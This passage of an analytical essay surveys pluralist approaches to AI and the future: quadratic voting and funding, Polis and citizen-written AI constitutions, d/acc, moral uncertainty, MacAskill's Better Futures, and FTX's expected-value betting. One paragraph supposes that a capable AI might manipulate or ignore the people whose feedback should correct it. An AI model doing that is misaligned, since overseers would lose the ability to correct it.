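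Weyl had already applied these ideas to AI in *How AI Fails Us*, written with Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021). They object to three aims they find in the leading AI companies: to outperform people, to make machines that work without them, and to put enormous resources under the control of a few engineers. They consider the last the most fundamental problem. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. This was roughly as much per employee as the Soviet Union invested in 1975 per employee of its state planning agency.

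Siddarth and colleagues also think companies have chosen the wrong kind of technology. New machines can replace workers or create new tasks for them. In the United States, these effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, but since then machines have replaced workers faster than they have created new tasks, and workers' share of national income has fallen. Siddarth and colleagues prefer tools that do what people cannot. They praise AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because computers were already better than people at this and the results help medical researchers.

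Siddarth and colleagues doubted that general intelligence was a meaningful goal and called pursuing it unproductive. General-purpose models have since become far more capable than they expected. This weakens their claim that centralised development does not work, but it makes the concentration of power they feared more serious.

### Quadratic voting

Pluralists have also designed ways for large groups to make decisions. Ordinary voting shows how many people want something but not how much they want it. Under quadratic voting, each person receives a budget of credits to spend across several issues. One vote on an issue costs one credit, two votes cost four, and *n* votes cost *n*² credits. A budget of 100 credits buys ten votes on one issue, or five votes on each of four.

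Suppose 60 residents mildly want a new road and spend one credit each, giving it 60 votes. The 40 residents whose homes it would spoil spend nine credits each, which buys them three votes apiece, and they win by 120 to 60. Under one person, one vote, they would have lost. If every vote cost one credit, they would have had 360 votes, and a few fanatics could easily outvote everyone else. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people stop buying roughly when another vote is no longer worth it to them, so they cast votes in proportion to how much they care.

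*A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) cites a proof that in large populations, if people act selfishly and independently, quadratic voting nearly maximizes the total of what the outcome is worth to each person in money. Quadratic voting therefore spreads decisions among many people, but the result is still judged by a single measure, much as a utilitarian would judge it. Value pluralists could still use quadratic voting to choose between parks and libraries, but they would not let anyone vote away a minority's rights.

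*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes collusion as quadratic voting's most concerning disadvantage, whether or not people have a fixed budget. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each need only ten credits between them. Even two people can gain from colluding. Suppose that each has 100 credits and cares about a different project. Voting alone, each gives their own project ten votes. If they agree to each spend 50 credits on each project, both projects get about 14 votes. This matches the general result in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) that each partner's voting power grows by a factor of √2.

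The problem is much worse when one person can pretend to be many. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) examines five online organisations that give votes to anyone who holds their digital tokens, without checking their identities. If these organisations adopted quadratic voting, an attacker who split tokens among fake accounts could capture a vote for between about 1/1,200 and 1/4,000 of what it would cost under one token, one vote. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker could match the voting power of all the honest participants with $74,900. An obvious attack might bring out more honest voters, but probably not enough to offset so large a drop in cost.

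Identity checks are the usual remedy for fake accounts. Gitcoin, a platform that raises money for open-source software, asks users to link social media accounts and pay some tokens to show that they are real. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), this prevents fake accounts but makes the system somewhat less decentralised, and real people can still collude. A government could use its electoral register instead. It would also need a secret ballot, so that vote buyers could not check whether sellers had voted as promised.

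### Quadratic funding

Buterin and colleagues extended the idea to funding public goods, such as free software or local news. People usually give too little to these because each donor gets only a small part of the benefit. Majority votes do not solve this, because they tend to underfund projects that matter a great deal to a small group.

Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. A hundred gifts of $1 have square roots that add up to 100, so the project receives $10,000. A single gift of $100 has a square root of 10, so the project receives $100. A sponsor pays the difference between what people gave and what the project receives. Sponsors have limited money, so Gitcoin scales these top-ups to fit the pool. The table shows three projects that each raised $100 and share a pool of $5,000.

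| Gifts | Amount under the formula | Top-up before scaling | Share of the pool | Final funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,853 | $4,953 |
| 4 gifts of $25 | $400 | $300 | $147 | $247 |
| 1 gift of $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

The rationale for the formula is that it leads selfish donors to stop giving at the point where more funding would no longer be worth the money. In the first project, if one donor gives slightly more, the full formula adds about $100 of funding for each extra dollar. A selfish donor will give more only if another $100 for the project is worth at least $1 to her. If it is worth exactly $1 to each of the hundred donors, it is worth $100 to them altogether, which is what it costs.

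This reasoning fails if donors are friends. The top-up is the sum of a bonus for every pair of donors. The hundred people who gave $1 each form 4,950 pairs, and each pair brings in $2, for a total of $9,900. Two partners who each give $10,000 to a sham project would turn $20,000 into $40,000. Buterin notes that they could win an unlimited amount if the sponsor's money were unlimited.

Donors can distort the result without being dishonest. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, imagine one project that helps two people and another that helps only one person, who has many friends. If the friends donate out of affection, the second project can take almost the whole pool even though it does less good. Something like this happened at Gitcoin. Six of eight volunteers who helped run its funding rounds told Miller and colleagues that the method favoured the most popular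 projects, and one said donors had no time to read the descriptions and backed names they remembered.

The three researchers designed a replacement that takes donors' connections into account. They report that Gitcoin has used it in 89% of its funding rounds since the method was introduced, distributing more than $4 million. Weyl helped invent both methods, and there were only eight interviews, but this adoption rate suggests that the people running the rounds found the new method better.

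Buterin's version infers donors' connections from their choices. Each pair of people has a limited bonus, which they divide among everything they both support, so two people who agree about most things add less to each project. He applies the same idea to voting. If Alice, Bob and Charlie vote alike on almost every issue, while David and Eve agree with each other on only one, David and Eve can outvote the other three on that issue because their agreement is more surprising.

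Buterin admits that somebody with many fake accounts could still extract too much money. The system also has a problem of principle, because members of a trade union or a religious minority often vote alike out of shared interests, and each of them would count for less than someone with unusual opinions. People would also have a reason to hide their ties. Weyl replies that few people would deny their social ties, because these bring so many other benefits. That may be true of public friendships, but donors can easily conceal a private agreement to split the proceeds.

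### Opinion mapping and citizens' deliberation

Buterin guesses that the success of collective decisions depends about 20% on the formal procedure and 80% on how people discuss the question beforehand. The best-known pluralist tool for discussion is Polis, a website where people write short statements about an issue and vote on each other's. Users cannot reply to statements, which removes most opportunities for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements that every group supports.

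One way to score the statements is to multiply the levels of support in each group. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one support a statement, it has 82% support overall but scores only 0.09. A statement with 65% support in both groups has less support overall but scores 0.42. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X, applies a similar principle. It shows notes that people rate as helpful even though those same people disagree about most other notes.

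Taiwan's government used Polis, through a process called vTaiwan, when it decided how to regulate Uber and similar services. Siddarth and colleagues report that more than half of the country's 24 million people have taken part in vTaiwan or used a government platform called Join. However, Join also hosts petitions, and signing one takes much less effort than discussing a law.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, how an AI chatbot should behave. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and improve its own answers during training.

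About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and the needs of disabled people. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The two did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias. The experiment demonstrated that a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. But it involved only Americans, Anthropic's staff edited the statements, and participants could not make the company use the result in its products.

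OpenAI ran a comparable exercise in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and compared their views with its own written rules. The participants' views mostly matched the rules. Where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes and set others aside, so the company again made the final decision.

Taiwan has connected deliberation more closely to the law. In 2024 its government sent text messages inviting people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. About 450 citizens met online in small groups, and later that year parliament passed a law that makes large platforms verify who is advertising.

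A citizens' assembly includes at most a few hundred people, and those who accept an invitation tend to have more time and interest than those who ignore it. Organisers answer that a random sample can represent the public better than a large crowd of volunteers, provided they correct for who agrees to come. The slow pace is harder to fix, because a good assembly takes months to recruit and inform, while AI companies release new models several times a year. Citizens could set general principles and leave regulators to apply them, which would save time but return some power to experts.

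### AI without a single set of values

Deliberation does not always end in agreement, though many alignment researchers hope that people would agree if they had enough time, information and freedom from bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, suggested in 2004 that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish to be. He meant everyone, not only his own circle, but his proposal assumes that people's improved wishes would be compatible.

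In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and propose dropping it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. They argue that deep disagreements have outlasted centuries of education and debate. Christians, for example, believe that each person has a soul, which Buddhists deny. Societies hold together anyway because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people live side by side without settling such questions.

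They make four recommendations for AI:

- Systems should know enough about their surroundings to behave appropriately. A rude joke may be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but not from technical support.
- Communities should be able to adapt the systems they use to their own norms.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- Governance should be polycentric, meaning that many overlapping centres of decision share it and none controls the rest. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would each have a role.

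Leibo and colleagues accept that preventing extinction may be of overriding importance, but they think this makes the problem of disagreement more urgent. Everyone can endorse survival in principle, but once a government proposes a particular policy, people disagree about who should give up what, and some cultures rank sacred values above survival. Even if countries agree on a policy, each may be tempted to leave the sacrifices to the others.

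Leibo and colleagues answer the possible charge of relativism by arguing that people can rigorously study which institutions keep the peace even when norms differ. Their proposal needs more agreement than they emphasise. They would let communities adapt a model only within limits that society sets, and they suggest that the company behind the original model could maintain basic safeguards, which somebody must still choose. A short list of safeguards that most traditions can accept, such as refusing to help with mass murder, would be much easier to agree on than a complete theory of the good.

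Their answer about very powerful AI is weaker. A capable enough system might manipulate or ignore the people whose feedback is supposed to correct it. Leibo and colleagues call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but do not explain how to build it.

### d/acc

Buterin's d/acc deals more directly with dangerous technology. Bostrom feared that if weapons of mass destruction became cheap, only intensive policing could protect civilisation. Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed making attacks less effective instead. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defence and decentralisation. He would speed up technologies that protect people better than they help attackers, especially those that people can use without trusting a central authority. Air filters, ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne viruses and tests that detect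 new diseases in sewage would make an engineered pandemic less deadly. Software that programmers can prove to be free of certain faults would make hacking harder. If such defences limited the damage one malicious person could do, there would be less reason to put everyone under surveillance.

Even a purely defensive technology can raise worries about control. In 2024 Google announced that Android phones would listen for signs of fraud during calls and warn the user. The phone itself would do the analysis, so no recording would reach the company. Buterin thought this was exactly the kind of tool d/acc needed, but Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, feared that it would lead to more oppressive monitoring. Buterin describes a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, that partly meets her objection by letting users choose which filters to turn on. People could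 then refuse a filter that treated some political opinion as dangerous and still keep the fraud protection.

Like other proposals to favour protective technology, d/acc cannot stop a weapon that has no defence. Rapid progress in AI also makes it harder to keep power dispersed, because if each advance speeds up the next, a small lead can grow until one developer dominates the rest. Buterin would respond by limiting how much of a powerful invention its creator can own, and by using methods such as quadratic funding to pay for public goods. But a government could enforce such limits only if it acted before the leading developer became too strong for it, or if it could count on that developer's cooperation.

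Buterin himself went further in January 2025, in *d/acc: one year later*. He first suggested making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to gain time in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover either all such chips or none, so no government could exempt itself. This is a form of central control, but a much narrower one than Bostrom's, since it would involve no surveillance and would not affect ordinary computers. It would depend on every major chip manufacturer taking part. A state that made its own chips could ignore the pause, and other countries would have to decide whether to stay paused while it pulled ahead.

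## Effective altruists who build pluralism into their own approach

Several founders of effective altruism accept much of the pluralist case. They doubt that anyone knows which moral theory is correct, and they fear concentrated power. Since 2025, William MacAskill has also argued that preventing existential catastrophe should not be an altruist's only aim. The founders reached these views largely by calculating expected value, the method pluralists distrust.

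### Acting without knowing which moral theory is correct

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about the facts. Two officials may agree on how many lives a surveillance system would save and still not know whether it would be wrong to build it. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend treating moral uncertainty much like ordinary risk where possible. We give each theory a credence, or degree of confidence, and multiply that by the score the theory gives each option. We then choose the option with the highest total across all the theories.

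Suppose a government must choose between strict central control of a dangerous technology and a voluntary scheme. On a utilitarian theory, central control scores +10 and the voluntary scheme +6. On a theory of rights, they score −30 and 0. If our credence in the utilitarian theory is p and the rest goes to the theory of rights, the totals are

central control: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

voluntary scheme: 6p

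Central control has the higher expected value only if p is above 30/34, or about 88%. Someone who is 80% confident in utilitarianism should therefore choose the voluntary scheme, which has an expected value of 4.8 compared with 2 for central control, even though they think central control is probably the better option. This is because the voluntary scheme loses only 4 points if utilitarianism is true, while central control loses 30 if the theory of rights is true.

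This result depends on counting a point under one theory as equal to a point under the other, and a different scale would change it a great deal.

| How we scale the scores | Credence in utilitarianism needed for central control to win |
|---|---|
| As given above | 88% |
| The gap between the two options counts equally on both theories | 50% |
| Utilitarian scores multiplied by 1,000, to include future people | 0.7% |

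It is hard to say which row is right. A utilitarian can say that two deaths are twice as bad as one, but many believers in rights would not say how many deaths are as bad as one unjust imprisonment. There is no obvious exchange rate even between two utilitarian theories that differ only on whether wellbeing consists of pleasure or of getting what one wants. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney suggests a partial solution of looking for groups of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to fix a common scale. This may help with closely related theories, but utilitarianism and Nozick's theory share much less.

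Weighting theories by how much they say is at stake has no natural limit, because someone can always propose a theory that claims more. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of three theories, which say that the best use of resources is a thousand, a hundred thousand, and ten billion times better than ordinary uses. The third will outweigh the others unless our confidence in the theories falls as fast as their claims rise.

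### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested a way to handle moral uncertainty without comparing theories on a common scale. We imagine a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and we do what they decide. They behave as if each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so a theory with 51% of the seats cannot ignore the rest. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* and favour voting rules of this kind.

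Suppose utilitarians hold 90 of 100 seats. Central control would now have the higher total score, 6 to 5.4. But suppose the parliament must also allocate a research budget, and getting their way on it is worth 40 points to the utilitarians and 10 to the rights delegates, each on their own scale. The rights delegates can offer to support the utilitarians' budget in return for their support for the voluntary scheme.

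Without a deal, the utilitarians have a 90% chance of winning each vote and can expect 45.6 points, while the deal guarantees them 46. It also raises the rights delegates' expected score from −26 to 0. Both sides accept, and nobody has to compare utilitarian points with rights points.

Without a budget to trade, however, the utilitarians would have refused, because the voluntary scheme alone gives them 6 points and they could expect 9.6 by refusing. The decision about central control therefore depends on what else happens to be on the agenda. The agenda is one of the important details that Bostrom left open when he presented the parliament as a kind of metaphor.

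### Dividing money among moral outlooks

Grantmakers face the same problem when they divide their budgets. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, described its policy of worldview diversification, which means dividing money among several plausible moral outlooks instead of giving it all to the one a calculation favors. Campaigns against cages, for example, help so many hens per dollar that a donor who gives each hen even a little moral weight might stop buying mosquito nets altogether. If the donor also counted future generations, all the money might move again.

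Diversification prevents these swings. It also makes sense if the first grants in a neglected field do more good than later ones. But a single foundation still decides which outlooks are plausible and how much money each receives. Diversification gives weight to several values without sharing power, so it addresses Berlin's concerns better than Weyl's.

### Why survival may not be enough

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, MacAskill (2025) examines what happens if humanity survives. He distinguishes "surviving", the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, from "flourishing", which is how good the future will be if we do, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach.

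Suppose that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view. Removing all the risk to survival would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

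MacAskill still sees a case for working on survival. He expects Flourishing to be harder to improve, and claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. He adds that people can accept this without being consequentialists, because he is describing which outcomes would be good, not claiming that any means of reaching them is permissible.

"No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series, helps explain the 10% figure, which looks strangely low. In it, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future most people would regard as close to ideal, a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live freely in many different cultures, at peace and among restored nature. But these people might own conscious digital minds as property, which could be a terrible wrong. Or they might give those minds the vote and soon lose control of society to a much larger digital population. On some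 moral views, leaving other galaxies empty would waste nearly all the value the future could have.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors may multiply rather than add. In their example, six scores between 0 and 1 (0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87) average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because one score is so low. They support this by surveying present moral outlooks, nearly all of which imply that a disaster is under way. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, people who care about foreigners as much as compatriots point to millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and many religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith. On most views, then, severe moral failures are normal, and people living through one may not notice.

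Moorhouse and MacAskill count a future as less than half as good as the best one if a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better. If their low percentages are right, we should hope for a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction over many societies that seem wonderful, even if those were guaranteed. They add that it could still be very wrong to choose such a gamble on other people's behalf.

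### Agreement and moral trade

People might still reach a narrow target if enough of them aimed at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether they would. Today's broad agreement about health and wealth is weak evidence that they would, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone is rich and healthy, people who value pleasure may want quite different things from people who value achievement. Even small differences in values can lead to large disagreements as people pursue those values further.

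Superintelligent advisers would not necessarily lead people to agree, either. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to pursue it rather than whether it is wrong. People might well prefer not to reflect if they learned that ideal reflection would make them care no more about their partner than about a stranger.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, the majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have the other galaxies. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works less well between groups that want to use all the same resources in incompatible ways.

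Threats could spoil these bargains. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to torture them unless people who care about animals gave them what they wanted. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. Concentrated power is another obstacle, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. Majority rule doesn't fully solve this, since a majority could ban what a minority values most.

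MacAskill put Flourishing at 5–10%, up from below 1% in *What We Owe the Future*. The prospect of trade made him more optimistic, but not enough to change his view that survival is the smaller problem.

### The case against maxipok

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi deny that futures are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, as a strict use of maxipok requires them to be. They imagine a world where small terrorist groups can make weapons able to kill everyone. In that world, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently entrench more authoritarian rule and less cultural variety, making the future 5% worse at all times.

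If a free future is worth 100, the expected value without a world government is 99% of 100, or 99. With one, it is 95. MacAskill and Assadi separate the change into two parts:

effect on the chance of survival: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1

effect on the future if we survive: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

Maxipok counts only the first part and recommends the world government, which makes things worse by 4.

They consider three reasons why futures might fall into two categories after all. First, any decent civilisation might gradually improve until it was almost ideal. But an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or avoid finding out. Second, value might have an upper limit that most surviving societies would approach, but badness probably has no similar limit, so some futures could be far worse than extinction. Third, the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that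 only futures devoted to it would count. Even then, rival groups could divide space, and the value of the whole would depend on how much went to the groups that used it well.

A defender of maxipok could also say that only extinction has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly and check each copy against stored originals. Whoever first settled a star system might hold it forever, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and by then have the AI needed to make the regime permanent.

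They therefore want altruists to work on any "grand challenge", meaning an event around which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include treaties that expire unless states renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and divided control over the institutions that govern advanced AI. A political pluralist could support all three. They also want responsible and humble people to design any institutions that will last, which raises the problem of who should choose those people.

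### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill had earlier joined Ord in promoting the "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe and then debate its future. The proposal faces a problem of enforcement as well as the problem of order that Cremer and Kemp raised. If one country began settling space while everyone else was still debating, it could decide humanity's future by itself, so a long reflection might need an authority strong enough to stop such a country.

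Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), by MacAskill, makes the goal more general. A viatopia is a society on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and the long reflection is one possible version. MacAskill contrasts this approach with those of utopians, who choose a final destination that later generations usually find appalling, and "protopians", who fix the most urgent problems one at a time. The protopian approach gives little guidance when many problems arrive together and some solutions conflict, such as speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down for safety.

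MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who has not yet chosen a career. He applies Rawls's idea of primary goods, things people want whatever else they want, to whole societies. Candidates include wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He would also include keeping options open, giving people time to examine their values, and having debates in which better arguments tend to win.

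MacAskill's list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, which would itself be a mild form of lock-in. A religious community that did not want its beliefs endlessly open to revision could reasonably say that viatopia was not neutral towards its way of life. He calls the list provisional, and has so far said little about who would set up the institutions or how dissenters could leave them.

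### Objections from other effective altruists

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter complained that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked too strong a version of maxipok. Bostrom had called it at best a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. To replace it, MacAskill and Assadi would need to show that people who pursued grand challenges would make better decisions in practice, and one imagined example of a world government does not show that. The same commenter suggested that most harmful kinds of lock-in would destroy over 90% of the future's value. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already fall under maxipok.

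Another commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or procedures should become permanent. An altruist who tries to improve lock-in may therefore end up trying to impose an outcome on others. This is a serious objection to promoting particular values, but it is weaker against treaties that expire, which rivals can accept without agreeing on anything permanent.

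A third questioned the argument about dividing space. If only a few groups shared space, helping one with better values could matter a great deal. But with millions of groups, good and bad choices would tend to average out and nobody could shift the average much, so survival would again be the main thing we could affect.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects to multiplying factors that range only from zero to one, because this leaves out futures worse than nothing. The post adds that with hundreds of such factors, the average future would be so far below the best that work on Flourishing would seem vastly more important than work on survival, however hard the work on Flourishing was. A model whose answers change this much with the number of factors cannot tell us much about priorities. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse himself warned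 that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best may sound barren even though it would be wonderful to live in.

### Whether diversity matters in itself

Most of these arguments treat diversity as insurance against being wrong. Someone who hedges between utilitarianism and a theory of rights may believe that only one of them is true. If utilitarianism is the true one, the hedge protected nothing of value. For Berlin, by contrast, a choice between liberty and security involves a real loss whatever we later learn. The hedger and the pluralist may support the same policy today, but more evidence or better arguments could persuade the hedger to stop protecting rights.

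"No Easy Eutopia" also assumes, for its formal argument, that for any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good. Many value pluralists deny this, for example when they compare a free but dangerous society with a safe but controlled one. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the assumption is substantial and conflicts with some reasonable views, but without it, expressing a future's value as a percentage of the best future's value makes no sense.

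In the world-government example, a 5% loss of value outweighs the benefit if world government removes less than a 5% risk of extinction, but not if it removes a 6% risk. MacAskill could still object on other moral grounds, since he does not claim that outcomes are all that matter, but his case against maxipok does not include such an objection.

*Convergence and Compromise* deals with personal ambition in a similar way. If the future is good only when it matches your values, you seem to have a reason to seize as much power as you can. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply mainly that we can do more good in a world where people would converge on the same values, so we should act as if we live in one. They mention that there may be other reasons not to seek power, which a believer in rights would have put first.

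MacAskill has since proposed a theory on which diversity matters in itself. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), based on his work with Christian Tarsney, starts from two imaginary worlds. In one, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In the other, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in the first. Total utilitarians must prefer the world of copies, because it contains more wellbeing, but MacAskill thinks the varied world is better.

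On the Saturation View, each additional life or experience of a given kind eventually adds less value than the one before, and the total value from that kind has an upper limit. Suppose, for example, that *n* equally happy lives of one kind are worth 100*n*/(*n* + 100). A thousand lives of the same kind are then worth about 91, while a hundred lives of each of ten kinds are worth 500. A total utilitarian would value both populations at 1,000. MacAskill's own version behaves almost like total utilitarianism until there are very many near-duplicates, so it would change little about how we treat people today.

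The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. *The Reified Referent*, a forum post, similarly argues that a pattern nobody experiences cannot be valuable and variety is at most a means to other things. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that such a strict rule would also deny any value to art, knowledge or nature beyond their effect on someone's wellbeing.

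MacAskill also points out that most of us would not want to relive our best moment forever. He argues that if variety matters within a life, it should matter across lives too, because the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental. He thus defends diversity by treating humanity somewhat like one person, a step that Rawls and Nozick rejected.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises the theory from a liberal position close to Mill's. It argues that variety is valuable because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, and that no theorist can map the possible kinds of experience in advance. On this view too, diversity is a means, not an end. The Institute disagrees with MacAskill about who works out what a good future contains, the philosopher with a formula or the people who will live in it.

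Followers of Mill and supporters of the Saturation View would judge a world differently if free people there all chose much the same way of life. Mill's followers might worry that people had stopped experimenting, but would not object to the choice itself as long as anyone could still live differently. On the Saturation View, the world would have lost value even if everyone in it were as happy as possible. MacAskill suggests that such people might agree to live in different ways for the sake of variety, but they would then have to decide who gives up the life they prefer.

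## Whether utilitarian reasoning is itself a danger

Moral uncertainty gives people a reason for caution only if they are actually uncertain, and critics of effective altruism worry about those who are not. They argue that anyone who sets out to maximise total good will eventually calculate that a reckless gamble or a broken promise is justified, and will act on that calculation where other people would refuse. The argument rests mostly on two cases, the collapse of FTX and Dan Hendrycks's charge in September 2026 that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happier machines.

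### FTX and the double-or-nothing bet

Sam Bankman-Fried founded both FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm. Alameda took billions of dollars of FTX customers' deposits, and when customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, FTX could not pay them. A year later a jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison, finding that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) quotes Kaplan as saying that Bankman-Fried knew Alameda was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. When the defence argued that customers would get their money back, Kaplan answered that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas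 and wins does not earn a lighter sentence.

Kaplan also described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth would continue. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, had testified to something like this, and Bankman-Fried had come close to saying it in public. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), recorded ten months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths would never interact, since otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway. He never quite said yes, but he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risk. When Cowen objected that repeated play would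 end in nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The table counts the present world as 1.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

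After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, and the chance that the world still exists is about one in 840. Another round always adds 2% to the expected value, so there is never a good moment to stop. A player who keeps following the rule indefinitely will almost certainly destroy everything, even though each round looked like an improvement.

The bet is a problem for people who maximise expected value, who are not quite the same group as those who put existential risk first. Anyone following maxipok would refuse the first round because it carries a 49% chance of the catastrophe they most want to prevent.

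Risk neutrality sounds more sensible when applied to money. A second billion dollars does little for a billionaire's own life, so most rich people have good reason not to stake the first billion on winning it. But a donor who buys mosquito nets can save roughly twice as many lives with twice the money, so they should apparently accept gambles that a selfish person would reject. Gamblers who want their wealth to grow over the long run use the Kelly criterion, a formula under which they would stake only 2% of their wealth on each bet at these odds. In 2020 Bankman-Fried argued on Twitter that someone like him should bet far more than the Kelly amount.

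Even for a donor, the argument holds only while the donor supplies a small share of a movement's funding. When one person supplies a large share, the second half of the fortune does less good than the first, and losing all of it does disproportionate harm. By 2022 Bankman-Fried was the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that had held him up as a positive example and withdrew its endorsement days after the collapse.

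### Whether the philosophy caused the fraud

Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that utilitarian reasoning influenced Bankman-Fried's conduct. She told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian, thought that utilitarian justifications of rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not work, and believed that the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he said elsewhere.

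There is also evidence against blaming utilitarian reasoning. A few days after the collapse, a Vox journalist asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front, and he agreed, though he later said he had meant the things companies do to look good. Plenty of people have committed enormous frauds without any moral theory, and thousands of effective altruists have made the same kinds of calculation and given a tenth of their salary to charity. One case can't establish that utilitarians steal more often than others. It does show that a sincere-sounding commitment to the greatest good is no protection against theft, and that the movement's leading donor had publicly defended reasoning that would justify risking the planet on a bet.

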